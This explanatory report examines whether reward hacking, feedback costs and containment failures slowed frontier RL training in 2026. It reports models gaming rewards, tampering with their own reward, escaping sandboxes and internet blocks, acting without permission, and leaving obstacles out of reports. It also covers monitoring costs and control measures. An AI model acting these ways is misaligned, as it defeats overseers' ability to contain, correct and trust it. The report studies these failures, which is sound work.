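| October | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Canceled | Acting without permission and misreporting its work |

Neither company gave the price of human feedback or a collapsing training run as its reason. But a laboratory would rarely announce these problems, since it can buy fewer comparisons or restart the run without telling anyone.

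### Time lost to reward hacking

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why the company discarded the three days of training in February. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a version saved before the model developed these habits, changed the environments and continued training.

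Reward hacking interrupted the training of a leading model, but only briefly, because Anthropic noticed the problem early. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had not detected the tendency to hack until late in training.

The April freeze lasted longer and had several causes. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and hacks and configuration errors began to appear faster than the company could fix them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the software and the review process, and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its training mix. Their faults ranged from reward hacking to tasks that did not work, and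 Anthropic doesn't say how common each was. It also doesn't say that training stopped during the freeze, or that the freeze delayed any model's release.

In this case, reward hacking and the cost of feedback were parts of the same problem. Hackable environments caused the damage, but Anthropic had too few people to review them. More reviewers might have shortened the freeze or made it unnecessary, if they were careful enough. Some existing reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training.

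### Were the escapes a result of reward hacking?

The pauses in summer and autumn followed containment failures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, the company's next model, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems. The post mentions reward hacking only as one of several kinds of misbehavior that become more dangerous in capable models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also attributes the first Astra delay to the model's growing skill at cyberattacks, so the delay hardly suggests that RL has stopped working.

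OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but kept holding back some smaller experiments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The September pause began when a research model in training got around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, and some agents reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed after OpenAI made repairs and improved its monitoring and shutdown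 systems, but doesn't mention any change to the rewards.

Reward hacking may still have contributed to the escapes. An agent that has learned to pursue a high score by any means may also try to get around security barriers. Fortune (2026) reported in September that both companies had named their RL environments as a source of the problem.

Anthropic tested this idea by training one of its larger models on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable, then putting it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it, and attacked simulated computers inside and outside the company. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several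 of Anthropic's public models.

The experiment shows that hackable environments can produce this kind of behavior, but all 80 of its environments had known flaws, compared with just over a tenth of those in Anthropic's normal training. The company says that such flaws were probably one cause of its own incidents, but not the only one. In those incidents, testers had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. The pauses therefore show that containment limited training in 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of reward hacking.

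From early April, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards and security. The company would have needed much of this work to protect its models from outside attackers even if every RL environment had been perfect.

### The size of the delay

These pauses were partial. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, according to Fortune (2026). Experts told the magazine that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than a thousandth of the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on research and development in 2025.

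Monitoring probably takes away more computing than the pauses did, because it continues after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used to generate the text it monitors. With a fixed budget, a developer then gets only $1/1.2$, or 83 percent, as many rollouts. Over a year, that loss equals two months of generation, whereas OpenAI's two announced pauses lasted 25 days in total. The 20 percent varies widely between workloads, and only part of it is due to reward hacking, because the monitors mainly look for unauthorized access, data theft and sabotage.

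The public record of stopped work is also incomplete. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in mid-August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks.

Whether a problem stops work depends on how serious it is and on the developer's rules. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February. A developer worried about losing its lead may keep training despite a problem that would have stopped it a year earlier.

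### The canceled release

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

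The model was, however, better at persisting when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. RL could easily produce such a trade-off, because an automatic check of the final result rewards persistence but can't detect whether the model should have asked first. OpenAI has not said that this happened, so the cancellation is only suggestive evidence of a flawed reward.

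GPT-6 Astra, the model before it, had looked much better on OpenAI's own tests. The company set traps in simulations of very hard or impossible security tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56 percent of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But in a different simulation, the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks. Training had removed the behavior that OpenAI's test measured, but not the general tendency.

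The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI only briefly. *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* (Asianet Newsable) reports that the company kept the underlying model for further RL. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 was due. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

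*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most safety tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, although it may have been worse in that model.

### What benchmark trends can't show

Benchmark scores show little sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks.

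It also reports 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, but that result relied on software features designed by OpenAI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 62.7 percent with its standard software. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen ExploitBench material in training, so it built a second version from 20 newer flaws. Astra still did far better on that version than GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress was fast even with these corrections, so the constraints on RL did not prevent it.

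Still, the index is too coarse to detect the pauses. At 14 to 16 points a year, a complete halt of 25 days would reduce the gain by about one point, and these pauses were far from complete. No one knows how fast the index would have risen without the constraints, either. The published trend would look the same even if better rewards would have raised the rate to 20 points a year.

Benchmarks also favor the kind of work for which RL has the best rewards. A test needs a way to grade answers, and a developer can often use the same kind of grading to train a model on similar tasks. FrontierMath problems have definite answers, and an attack on a computer either works or fails. There is no comparable check for whether advice is good or whether a model should have asked before acting. Benchmark scores can also be too high if a model cheats, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

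### RL with and without reliable checks

If the quality of the reward limits RL, gains should be smaller where results are hard to check. Some published results fit this pattern. GRPO raised a model's average mathematics score by 19 points in the SCOPE-RL experiments. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained another model with a rubric and raised its score on health advice by only 4.6 points. But the two scales can't be compared directly, and there may have been more room for improvement in mathematics.

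The ByteDance experiments are better evidence, because performance on automatically checked tasks kept improving after performance on preference-scored tasks had stalled in the same run. However, the tasks differed in ways other than how they were rewarded.

Kenton and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of a reliable check by keeping the task the same and removing the answer key. Without the key, accuracy was 4.7 points lower, and the loss was larger if training continued past peak accuracy. Debate recovered almost half of the 4.7 points, so better supervision can partly replace a missing check.

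The loss could be larger on tasks such as writing or strategy, where even an expert may not be sure which answer is best, and it is also harder to measure. In the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, policies fooled the judge of a public writing benchmark, which shows that scores on such tasks can overstate the gains from RL. Inflated scores would hide the difference that researchers are looking for.

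Other evidence points the opposite way. Lee and colleagues improved summaries and dialogue using AI preferences alone, and GPT-6.2's higher score on professional work suggests that progress is not confined to mathematics and code. Even so, early reactions to that model were mixed at best. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and is good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. He bases this partly on users' comments, most of which were negative, and offers no measurements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new models very smart but conceded that the company has more work to do to make them pleasant to work with.

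### Compute, environments or oversight?

In long runs by Khatri and colleagues, more compute brought steady and predictable gains, which supports the view that computing power is the main limit. Ord also emphasizes compute but is more pessimistic, because he thinks each attempt at a long task teaches a model too little for the compute it uses. Barber and Denain's interviews suggest that the main limit for companies that buy RL tasks is the supply of good environments. Zhu and Kang expect human data to become the bottleneck.

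Anthropic's experience in April supports a narrower version of the argument about environments. The company had plenty of environments but had checked too few of them. More chips would have let it train longer on the same mix, including the flawed tenth, and buying more environments would have lengthened the review queue. The ByteDance results also support this version, since five million extra prompts did not improve the model until the researchers discarded most of them.

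The compute limit can also ease quickly. If GPT-6.2 Astra does the same work for less than a third of the cost, as OpenAI's figures imply, a fixed budget pays for more than three times as many attempts as it did 11 weeks earlier. Part of this saving may come from lower prices, and the cost of using a model differs from the cost of training one. But the model's reports on its own work did not improve over the same period, and extra attempts can't fix that unless honest reports earn a higher reward than reports that leave something out.
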